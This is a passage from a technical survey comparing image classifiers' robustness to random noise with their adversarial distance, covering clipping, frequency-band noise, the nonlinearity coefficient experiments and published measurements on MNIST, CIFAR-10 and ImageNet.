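The 100 results in the 2018 procedure are not independent, so their median is less precise than this. An alternative is to give each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one direction and read the step from the combined error curve. In the equal-distance case, this uses 40% as many image-direction pairs as the 2018 procedure and has a standard deviation of about 1.3%. Adding new images generally improves precision more than adding directions for the same images, because it also reduces the uncertainty that comes from which images happen to be in the sample.

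### Clipping to valid pixel values

A long step pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping, the usual remedy, sets these values to the nearest limit. As the step lengthens, each value changes steadily until it reaches a limit and stays there, so the image's path bends whenever another value stops changing.

Clipping also shortens the perturbation. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) shows how to correct for this exactly. The algorithm calculates the scale at which each value reaches its limit and sorts these scales. Between consecutive scales, the squared length of the clipped perturbation grows linearly with the square of the scale, so the algorithm can solve for the scale that gives the desired length instead of guessing repeatedly, as earlier software did.

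For example, suppose an image has only two values, 0.9 and 0.5, and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 0.3 would raise the values by 0.18 and 0.24, but the first can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so the actual change has length 0.26. Multiplying the direction by 0.354 instead of 0.3 raises the values by 0.1 and 0.283, which restores the length to 0.3.

The correction restores the noise's length but not its direction. In MNIST images, most pixels are background with value 0. Clipping removes the negative noise there and keeps the positive noise, so the background gets brighter on average. Uniform brightening accounts for about a third of the squared length of the remaining background noise, compared with a tiny fraction in ordinary isotropic noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a related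 effect, in which clipping makes perturbations resemble the original image because a pixel already at its maximum can only get darker.

Path error still cannot fall along a clipped path if marks are permanent. But the clipped path bends, so it differs from the straight segment between the original image and the clipped one, and a published result should state which path the search followed. The 2018 procedure avoids this problem because it adds noise after preprocessing and does not clip.

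### Noise at chosen spatial frequencies

Yin and colleagues tested whether real networks respond differently to different patterns of noise. They added striped patterns of fixed length to CIFAR-10 test images, one spatial frequency at a time, and measured the error on 1,000 images for every frequency. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Compared with that network, one trained with Gaussian noise and another trained with adversarial examples were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest.

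Yin and colleagues also filtered random noise to keep only a band of frequencies and rescaled it to length 8 in each colour channel. For the narrowest low-frequency band, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks. For high-frequency noise, the other two did much better. This is a real case of the ranking reversal from the example of classifiers A and B, since covariance-shaped noise is mostly low-frequency, while isotropic noise is mostly at higher frequencies. However, they did not measure error-preserving steps, and covariance-shaped noise contains a wider range of frequencies than the narrowest band.

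Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, searched one small block of frequencies at a time for the smallest perturbation that changed a network's prediction. For MNIST and ImageNet networks, the decision boundary was close at low frequencies and far at high ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. When they swapped the high and low frequencies in the images and retrained the networks, the MNIST and ImageNet patterns largely reversed, so they come mainly from the data rather than the network's design.

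The differences disappeared when the search used a random set of perpendicular directions instead of frequencies. A small synthetic example with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes, shows why. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that dimension, 102 in a three-dimensional subspace that excluded it, and 28 in a random three-dimensional subspace. The last distance is much shorter than 102 because a random subspace nearly always includes a small component of the direction that separates the classes. Isotropic sampling likewise gives an overall figure but cannot show which patterns a classifier is sensitive to.

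Sensitivity to different frequencies also varies between datasets. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that a CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while a network for SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, was sensitive only to low ones.

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) extends these tests to 76 networks and compares them with 14 people on ImageNet pictures with noise added in narrow frequency bands. Noise impaired people's recognition mainly within a range of about one octave, a doubling of frequency. The harmful range was more than twice as wide for the networks, and adversarial training widened it further.

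*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images, first measuring how faint a pattern they could detect at each frequency. It then added noise of equal strength in different frequency bands and asked two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, to classify pictures. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting faint patterns. Both models are from the same family, so the result may not hold for others.

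Training can make a classifier's first layer more sensitive to some directions than to others. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that versions fine-tuned for adversarial robustness suppress high frequencies in the first layer. Isotropic noise is mostly high-frequency on the scale of natural images, so it would lose much of its strength there, while covariance-shaped noise would lose much less.

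*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses single-frequency tests on CIFAR-10 to compare networks with most of their weights removed, and averages the loss of performance over all frequencies. This average gives every frequency equal weight, as isotropic noise does, so it hardly reflects how often each pattern occurs in photographs. The paper also lists results for low and high frequencies separately, which avoids this problem.

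### Large perturbations that leave the output unchanged

Some directions never lead to an error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for perturbations that do not change a network's output at all, however large they are. If a network's first layer computes fewer weighted sums than there are input values, some changes to the input cancel out in every sum. With 3,072 input values and 768 independent sums, these changes form a subspace of 2,304 dimensions. Chen and colleagues searched this subspace for the combination that altered an image most while keeping its pixels close to the valid range.

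On CIFAR-10, the resulting images were hard for people to recognise, but a ResNet-50 classified them exactly as before. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value reduced the network's accuracy by 32 percentage points. A network can therefore be completely insensitive to some very long perturbations and still have a short adversarial distance.

An isotropic direction almost never lies entirely within a subspace that the first layer discards, but most of it may. In the example with 768 sums, typically a quarter of the squared length of an isotropic perturbation, or half its length, reaches the rest of the network. In many networks the first layer discards no such subspace, because it produces more values than it receives. Chen and colleagues varied the number of first-layer outputs by changing the spacing at which the layer scans the image.

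The 2018 preprocessing projects the normalised image to 810 values, which would remove about half the length of an isotropic perturbation of that image before it reached the network. Philipp and Carbonell added their noise to the 810 values, so none of it was lost this way.

### Matching the directions to the question

For sensor noise, a natural starting point is to add independent noise to each pixel and clip the values to the valid range, since a camera can't produce values outside it. The result is easier to use when reported as a standard deviation per pixel value than as a total length. Real sensor noise tends to vary with brightness. Franceschi and colleagues tested noise that similarly depends on the image, affecting a few pixels in some images and most pixels in others.

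Covariance-shaped directions suit questions about variation within the data, such as how large a typical difference between images a classifier can tolerate. They are also better for comparing datasets with different scales or resolutions. But they don't represent specific real-world changes well, because they reproduce only how pairs of pixel values vary together and contain no edges or objects. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise that had the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency. The network was 46% accurate on the heaviest fog, while a normally trained network was 74% accurate.

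Isotropic directions and Euclidean length are the simplest choice for comparing the random-direction distance with the adversarial distance, and both measurements should use the same clipping rule. The expected ratio of the two distances for a flat boundary is then known in advance, so a different ratio reveals something about the boundary's shape. With covariance-shaped directions, a ratio ten times as large may mean only that the nearest part of the boundary lies in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

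## Experiments on randomly generated network architectures

Philipp and Carbonell wanted a number that could be computed before training a neural network and would predict how well the trained network would do on new data. They were not trying to rank finished classifiers by robustness. Their candidate was the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC), and they used the error-preserving step to check that networks with a high NLC are sensitive to small input changes. The experiments support this well for random changes, but they did not include adversarial ones.

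### What the nonlinearity coefficient measures

A network f turns an input x into a list of class scores f(x). Its Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes, with one entry for how fast each score changes as each input value changes. The coefficient is

NLC = √( average over x of trace(J(x) · Cov_x · J(x)ᵀ) / trace(Cov_f) )

where Cov_x is the covariance of the inputs and Cov_f is the covariance of the scores that the network gives them. The numerator is the average squared length of the change in the scores if an input moved by one whole covariance-shaped direction and the scores kept changing at their initial rate. The denominator is the total variance of the scores over the data.

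For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b, the Jacobian is A everywhere, so the numerator and denominator are both trace(A · Cov_x · Aᵀ) and the coefficient is 1. The function sin(10x) of a single standard normal input has a coefficient of 10, because its slope reaches 10 while its output stays between −1 and 1. Philipp proved that for normally distributed inputs the coefficient is at least 1, and that it equals 1 only for linear functions.

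The formula also predicts how much noise a network can take. If an input moves by c times a covariance-shaped direction and the Jacobian describes the change accurately, then

typical change in the scores ≈ c × NLC × typical spread of the scores

At c = 1/NLC, the noise changes the scores by as much as they typically vary across the dataset, so many predictions should change. The distance inputs can move before errors rise should therefore be roughly proportional to 1/NLC. This relationship isn't true by definition, because the NLC is computed without labels or errors.

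Randomly designed networks can have enormous coefficients because the effects of successive layers multiply. The nonlinear function between two layers of weighted sums, called the activation function, has a coefficient of its own for standard normal inputs. In wide networks with batch normalization, a network with 48 copies of this function should have roughly that coefficient to the 48th power. Philipp and Carbonell compared this estimate with measurements on untrained 49-layer networks:

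| Activation function | Coefficient of one copy | Estimate for 48 copies | Measured in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1.017 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| Tanh | 1.085 | 50 | 60 |
| ReLU | 1.211 | 9,793 | 7,376 |
| Tanh of the absolute value | 2.335 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate failed for two activation functions based on squaring, which made the scores of a few inputs grow out of control in deep networks.

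### Drawing and training 750 networks

Philipp and Carbonell drew 250 architectures at random for each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and waveform-noise. Each of the 5,000 examples in waveform-noise consists of 40 measurements of a wave, rather than an image, and belongs to one of three classes. All the networks were fully connected and had between 3 and 49 layers. Philipp and Carbonell adjusted the layer widths to give each network about a million trainable weights. They also randomly varied the activation function, the type of normalization, the scale of the initial weights, and the skip connections, which add values from one layer to those of a later layer.

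They trained each architecture with 40 starting learning rates, which set the size of the weight updates, and kept the run with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Each rate was three times the one before, so the highest was about 4 × 10¹⁸ times the lowest. Including some retraining, the study took 55,000 training runs. The search had to be this wide because networks with high coefficients tend to have huge gradients and need tiny updates. With a single standard learning rate, many of them would have looked untrainable.

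On all three datasets, the coefficient before training was closely related to the test error after training. The lowest test errors came from networks that started with a coefficient between about 1 and 3, a range that Philipp later widened to 1 to 5. Networks that started above 10⁵ did no better than guessing on test data. Some networks with low coefficients still did badly because their average score was more than 1,000 times as large as the differences in score between inputs.

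### The 2018 check with random noise

Poor test results could mean that a network had failed to fit its training data. To rule this out, Philipp and Carbonell retrained the waveform-noise networks with 60 learning rates and no early stopping. Several networks with very high coefficients then reached zero or near-zero training error, one of them with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Their poor test results were therefore due to a failure to generalise.

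Philipp and Carbonell expected networks with a high coefficient to be sensitive to small input changes, and they measured the error-preserving step on test inputs as a "sanity check". For most of these networks, extremely small random perturbations raised the error. The slopes in the formula therefore do correspond to changes in actual predictions.

However, many of these networks were already at chance accuracy on the test set. With ten classes, that is about 10%, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the step ends when about half of the network's correct predictions have changed. For these networks, the step length measures how quickly predictions change rather than how long useful accuracy lasts.

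### Noise tests on inputs the networks had learned

In the 2021 follow-up, Philipp trained fully connected networks to the lowest training error they could reach, then tested them on their training inputs. Even some networks with very high coefficients then classified most inputs correctly without noise, so adding noise could substantially increase their error.

Philipp found a strong association between the coefficient and median error sensitivity (MES), the inverse of the error-preserving step, in networks with an MES of up to 10⁹. Many of these networks had near-zero training error. Because the tolerance is relative, their individual MES values are unstable, and the plot is a poor guide to differences between networks with similar coefficients.

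Some association was to be expected, because the coefficient (NLC) and MES both use noise with the covariance of the data. A more specific test uses the noise-corrupted error, which is the error after blending each input with a noise vector at weight w. Philipp plotted this error against the NLC for several noise weights on CIFAR-10 and waveform-noise. At each weight, the noise left the error unchanged for one group of networks and raised it to the level of guessing for the other. The two groups were separated close to NLC = 1/w.

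This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the formula predicted the noise level at which the networks would fail, not just how they would rank. For a network with a coefficient of 1,000, that level is 0.1%. A 0.1% change in each pixel of an image would almost certainly be invisible.

The rule does not hold for every function. For a standard normal input x, take f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(10,000x) and a classifier that checks whether f(x) is positive. The sine term is tiny but very steep, which gives f a coefficient of about 71, so the rule predicts failure at noise of about 1.4% of the input's spread. But the sine term can only affect predictions when x is within 0.01 of zero, as it is for fewer than 1% of inputs, so the classifier is hardly more fragile than one without that term. Philipp acknowledges that a network could similarly have enormous gradients in only a tiny part of the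 input space. The trained networks in the study evidently did not behave like this, and Philipp found that their Jacobians tended to stay accurate over a large part of the range of their outputs.

### From noise sensitivity to overfitting

Philipp uses these results to explain why networks with high coefficients overfit, meaning they do well on training data but badly on new data. One can think of a test input as a training input of the same class plus a perturbation. If much smaller perturbations already change the prediction, what the network learned at the training input will not carry over to the test input.

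To check this, Philipp repeated the noise test but moved each training input towards the nearest test input instead of a noise vector. The pattern was almost the same. Some networks were unaffected and others became much worse, and the coefficient largely determined which. The error rose slightly less at a given weight than with noise, partly because the nearest test input is closer than a typical noise vector.

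Part of this result was inevitable, because a network that is right on the training inputs and wrong on the test inputs must start making errors somewhere between them. But for a network with a coefficient of 1,000, the pattern implies that errors become common after roughly a thousandth of the distance from a training input to a test input. The correct prediction then holds only in a tiny region around each training input, and ordinary test inputs fall far outside it. This convincingly explains overfitting in networks with very high coefficients.

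The error is harder to interpret at the end of the path, w = 1, where the test input has completely replaced the training input. Philipp describes this error as a version of the test error. That is only true if the two inputs have the same label, but Philipp describes choosing the test input by distance alone. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image by pixel distance often belongs to another class. A network that classified it correctly would then be marked wrong, because the test still uses the training input's label. This doesn't affect the evidence from very small w, where the input is still almost entirely the training image.

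The argument also explains less about networks with low coefficients. With a coefficient of 3, the rule predicts failure a third of the way to a noise vector. The nearest test input is about two thirds as far away as the noise vector, so the same distance would be about halfway to that input. Whether the network fails there depends on how sensitive it is in that direction compared with its average sensitivity. Philipp also found that no single coefficient gave close to the lowest test error for every type of architecture. Researchers can therefore use sensitivity to noise to rule out bad networks, but not to choose the best of the reasonable ones.

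Low sensitivity does not guarantee good generalisation. Philipp observed that some networks with coefficients close to 1 had higher training and test errors because they were too nearly linear to fit the data.

### Evidence from other measures of sensitivity

Other researchers have found the same link with different measures. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over test inputs. This reflects the average response to very small isotropic noise. They trained thousands of fully connected networks, including 2,160 that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so differences in test accuracy among those 2,160 could not come from failures of training. Networks with larger Jacobians tended to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy,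 both on CIFAR-10 and on the other image datasets in the study.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Generalisation worsened and the size of the Jacobian increased when they trained on random labels, left out data augmentation (shifted copies of the training images), or computed each update from the whole training set instead of small batches. These comparisons are more informative than a scatter plot of unrelated architectures, but they do not show that the higher sensitivity caused the worse generalisation, since each change could have affected both separately.

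The link was much weaker for individual images. Most of the images with the largest Jacobians were misclassified, but some misclassified images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. A network can misclassify an image and still give the same answer under any small perturbation. Average sensitivity is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't reliably identify the images they misclassify.

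Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*. They added independent normal noise to the inputs and measured sensitivity as the variance of the resulting change in the scores. Across popular architectures of different widths, trained on part of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss was 0.97. In a separate comparison of four VGG and ResNet architectures with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation was 0.65. Sensitivity seems to predict generalisation best when the networks differ greatly, as the random architectures of 2018 and 2021 did.

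The two groups disagree about whether to measure sensitivity before or after softmax, the function classifiers usually use to turn their scores into probabilities. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the scores. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite, with correlations of 0.12 for the probabilities and 0.41 for the scores. They point out that softmax is almost flat when a network is very confident, so even large changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. Both findings could be correct, because the studies used different networks and predicted different quantities (the gap in accuracy in one and the test loss in the other).

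The error-preserving step avoids this choice because softmax never changes which class has the highest score. It also reflects the network's behavior over the whole length of a perturbation, while a Jacobian describes only its behavior very close to an input. But it requires labels and many more passes through the network.

### How far the results extend

The main strength of the 2018 and 2021 experiments is their variety. Philipp and Carbonell did not choose the architectures to suit the coefficient, and the search over learning rates gave each one a fair chance to perform well. The pattern also appeared on three quite different datasets. But architectures drawn at random from a list of design options are not a representative sample of the networks people use. Philipp notes that results combined across architectures depend on which ones are included, and this set included unusual activation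 functions and very deep networks without skip connections.

The image inputs were also very different from ordinary photographs, because the random projection removed their spatial arrangement. This suits fully connected networks, which don't use information about which pixels are neighbours, but a convolutional network could not have exploited the structure of the images. Philipp later trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their coefficients also predicted test error, but the plots of MES and noise-corrupted error cover only the fully connected networks.

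The 2018 experiments used only one random initialisation per architecture, so chance may account for some of the differences between individual networks. Philipp later found that the coefficient before training varied little between initialisations, but this does not show how much the error-preserving step would vary if the same architecture were trained again.

### Why the coefficient says little about adversarial distance

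Philipp and Carbonell listed adversarial robustness as future work in 2018, and Philipp did so again in 2021. Neither study measured adversarial distances. Novak et al. and Forouzesh et al. distinguish the average sensitivity they measured from sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, although Novak et al. cite other studies in which some measures of adversarial robustness correlated with generalisation.

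The coefficient cannot substitute for the adversarial distance, because every linear function has a coefficient of 1, wherever its decision boundary lies. For example, the earlier classifier that adds up the pixels of 5 by 5 images of vertical and horizontal lines has an adversarial distance of 0.05 when the brightness difference is 0.01. The sum is 0.25 above or below the boundary, and its standard deviation over the data is also 0.25, so covariance-shaped noise takes 5% of the images across the boundary at c = 0.61. If the line is equally likely to be in any row or column, this noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.2, or 24 times the adversarial distance.

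Reducing the brightness difference to 0.001 cuts the adversarial distance to 0.005, a tenth of its previous value. The data and the noise also vary only a tenth as much in the direction of the boundary, so the error-preserving step stays at c = 0.61 and the coefficient stays at 1.

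## Random and adversarial distances measured on image classifiers

A network's response to random noise does not determine its adversarial distance, so comparing the two requires measuring both on the same classifier. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value crosses it with probability 1 − Φ(r/σ). Some trained classifiers have error rates under noise that are very close to this value. Others are far from it, often because the attack used to measure r did not find the nearest error.

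### The first comparisons

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to adversarial examples in neural networks and tested the same networks with random noise. On MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made a classifier wrong. They reported its typical change per pixel (the square root of the average squared change), which is directly comparable to the standard deviation of Gaussian noise.

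| Classifier | Adversarial change per pixel | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Linear classifier on learned features | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the network with layers of 200 units, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made every prediction wrong, while noise almost five times as strong caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. Even under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, the network still classified about half of the images correctly.

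A flat boundary would produce an even larger gap. A change of 0.065 in each of 784 pixels has a length of 1.8, or six standard deviations of the stronger noise. If every image were that far from a flat boundary, fewer than one noisy copy in a billion would cross it. The linear classifier shows a similar mismatch even though its boundaries are exactly flat, so curvature cannot fully explain the mismatch. Some images probably lie much closer to the boundary than the average. The search may also have overestimated the distances, because it considered only images of one chosen class with pixel values between 0 and 1.

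*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports the same contrast for two MNIST classifiers and an ImageNet network. It also reports that when noise was added to the adversarial images, many stayed misclassified until the noise was considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created them. Adversarial examples therefore belong to larger regions of errors rather than being isolated points, as one would expect if an attack had only just crossed a nearly flat boundary.

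In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for support vector machines, classifiers that try to leave a wide gap between the boundary and the training examples. One task was to tell the digits 4 and 5 apart, and the other was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image vector to length 1. For each training image, they looked for the largest radius at which no more than 1% of 500 random perturbations changed the prediction, and they used an attack to estimate the adversarial distance. The averages were:

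| Task and classifier | Adversarial distance | Noise radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Digits, cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The flat-boundary formula gives a ratio of √d/2.33 at a tolerance of 1%, which is 12 for the digits and 24 for CIFAR-10. The measured ratios agree very well with these values, even for the quadratic and cubic classifiers, whose boundaries can curve. The CIFAR-10 figures are somewhat uncertain because of rounding. A reported distance of 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, which puts the ratio between 21 and 29.

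Fawzi and colleagues did not report the noise radius for support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel. These classifiers often assign small pockets of the input space to one class and everything else to the other. An image outside the pockets may then have an infinite noise radius, because random perturbations almost never land in a pocket. For neural networks, the study reported only adversarial distances.

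### Distances in random subspaces

The 2016 study by Fawzi and colleagues extended the comparison to neural networks. For 1,000 images per network, they divided the length of the smallest successful perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace by the adversarial distance and then by √(d/m), so a result of 1 means that the √(d/m) law holds. The averages and standard deviations were:

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
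|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

On average, the prediction is at most 10% off. The spread is larger for the LeNet networks mostly because their inputs have fewer dimensions. A subspace with one hundredth of the input dimension has about 8 dimensions for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet, and distances vary more between random subspaces when the subspaces are small. The same search method produced both distances in each ratio. If it overestimated them by the same factor, the error would cancel, so the results support the law more strongly than they support the individual distances.

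The measurements stop at m/d = 1/100, which is far from a single random direction. For m = 1, Fawzi and colleagues show only one example, a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels as an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random perturbation is plainly visible, the one from a ten-dimensional subspace is much less visible, and the adversarial one is the smallest.

Extending the table to m = 1 would have required medians, because the average distance to a flat boundary along a random line is infinite. Franceschi and colleagues later filled part of this gap by measuring VGG-19's robustness to fully random noise as a percentile.

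### Predicting adversarial distance from errors in noise

If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise is enough to calculate the adversarial distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this on five networks. They used the flat-boundary formula in reverse:

adversarial distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the share of noisy copies of an image that the network misclassifies, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point below which a standard normal number falls with probability μ. For μ = 1%, the distance is 2.33σ. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes 1% errors on a CIFAR-10 image, the formula puts the nearest error 0.23 away, although the noisy copies themselves are about 5.5 away.

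For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the σ that gave a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image step by step to increase the network's loss while keeping the perturbation within a set length. They tested five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one trained on images with added noise of up to σ = 0.4. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and one trained with noise.

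Ford and colleagues plotted the medians for groups of 50 images, and most of these lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, with longer adversarial distances than the formula predicted from its errors in noise. One possible reason is that the formula assumes a single boundary. If nine equally distant boundaries each contributed a ninth of the 1% error rate, each would be 3.06σ away, 31% further than predicted. The comparison also gives little information about the most robust images, because the attack searched only up to a distance of 1.

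Predictions for individual images can be much less accurate. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases, which predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error at only 0.024, with the label "indri". If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would have labelled 38% of the noisy copies "indri", but the paper gives no rate for that class. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error at 0.159, and the prediction given in the paper was 0.081. That prediction matches an error rate of 2.1%, but the paper states 0.21%, which would give 0.115.

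For noisy images, a related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, among error regions of a given probability, those with flat boundaries are furthest from typical noisy points. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, for example, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error. Randomized smoothing, which derives guarantees from predictions under noise, relies on similar geometry.

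Ford and colleagues estimated this median distance from 1,000 noisy copies of each image and found that all five networks came close to the limit. A network can therefore become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, which could in principle be much larger than the distance from its noisy copies.

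### Large noise that misses nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that even large random noise usually fails to reveal adversarial weakness. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs into two-class problems and trained a small convolutional network for each. They then tried to change the network's prediction for every correctly classified image by moving the image in the direction that increased the loss fastest. On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for about 90% of test images in a typical problem.

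They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the successful attack. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the draws have a length close to the maximum. An image counted as sensitive to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its prediction. The table compares the typical results on test images with those for a flat boundary at the distance of the attack:

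| Dataset | Measured, 5 times the attack | Flat boundary | Measured, 10 times the attack | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 13% | 0.002% | 57% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 5% | almost 0 | 36% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | almost 0 | 41% | 0.003% |

Noise at twice the attack length affected fewer than 0.4% of images in every dataset. At ten times the attack length, it affected only 2.5% of images for one large ImageNet network and 1.4% for another.

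The study presents these results as evidence of stability in random noise, but in most cases the share of images that fail is far higher than a flat boundary would give. The most likely explanation is that the attack was weak. It tried only one straight direction, so the nearest error was often closer than the one it found. On CIFAR-10, if the nearest error were at about 60% of the attack length, half of the images would fail at ten times the attack length. The attack also tested lengths in steps of about 0.02, so an image 0.004 from the boundary would have a recorded distance of 0.02.

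Fashion-MNIST differs at the larger multiple, where fewer images failed than the formula predicts. A weak attack cannot explain this, because it would overestimate the distance to the boundary, and using the shorter true distance would make the prediction even higher. The boundary must bend away from some images at that range.

Sutton and colleagues also explain when random noise can reveal a weakness. They consider two classes that each fill half of a high-dimensional ball, with a flat boundary between them. If the halves touch, many points lie very close to the boundary, and a random perturbation of fixed length has a substantial chance of changing the prediction, however many dimensions there are. If there is a gap between the halves, that chance shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. The gap protects against small attacks, but it also makes random tests unlikely to detect the nearby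 boundary.

The measurements in the two studies do not conflict. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the noise must be 24 times as long as the adversarial distance to cause 1% errors, or about 20 errors in 2,000 draws. At ten times the adversarial distance, it would take about 70 million draws on average to find a single error. Sutton and colleagues kept the noise at small multiples of the adversarial distance, where errors are rare. Ford and colleagues raised the noise until errors were common, then calculated the distance to the boundary. Their method is practical, but it depends on the boundary having a similar shape near the image and far away, so it could miss a thin spike of errors close to the image.

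The studies disagree about training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in the share of CIFAR-10 images they could attack, and a large loss of accuracy. Part of the difference may come from how Sutton and colleagues counted vulnerable images. They considered an image vulnerable if the attack succeeded at any length up to 5, but their successful attacks had average lengths between about 0.4 and 1.5. Their count would not have changed if noise training had doubled an image's adversarial distance from 0.5 to 1.

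Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give further evidence that noise training can help. They used an artificial classification problem with a known correct boundary and approximated training on unlimited data. Restricting the attack to images that could occur in the data removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors tended to be close to the correct boundary, on images that are also hard for people. The benefit may be much smaller with limited data and real photographs.

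### Upper and lower limits on the adversarial distance

An attack gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, usually by an unknown amount.

Bastani and colleagues compared methods for finding errors in LeNet's classification of MNIST images. They counted the images for which each method found an error without changing any pixel by more than 20 of 255 brightness levels. Szegedy and colleagues' method found errors for 1.32% of images, while Bastani and colleagues' method found them for 7.15% in about the same time. A faster attack based on a single gradient found an error for only one of 10,000 test images.

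Their method uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within a cell around each image. Finding the nearest point in that cell where a chosen competing class scores highest is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. Bastani and colleagues searched only inside the cell and only for the class with the second-highest score, so their distance is also an upper limit, though often a much tighter one.

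A weak attack is especially misleading when it also produces the training examples. Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet on adversarial examples from the older method, and the network mostly learned to resist that method. The share of vulnerable images fell by a quarter when measured with the older method, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but hardly changed when measured with the better one, from 7.15% to 6.97%.

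Formal verification can bound the adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction. A verifier checks whether any perturbation within a given distance changes the prediction. That distance is a lower limit if the verifier proves that none does, and an upper limit if it finds one that does. A complete verifier always reaches one of these results with enough computing time, so repeating the test at different distances narrows the gap between the limits as far as needed. An incomplete verifier is usually faster, but it may reach neither result, and its lower limit can be far below the true distance.

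Measuring an error rate by random sampling does not depend on how well an algorithm searches for adversarial examples. If a classifier gets 1% of 10,000 noisy copies of an image wrong, the standard error of that rate is about 0.1 percentage points. A sampling error of that size changes the adversarial distance given by Ford and colleagues' formula by less than 2%. Any larger inaccuracy in the distance comes from the formula's assumption that the decision boundary is flat.

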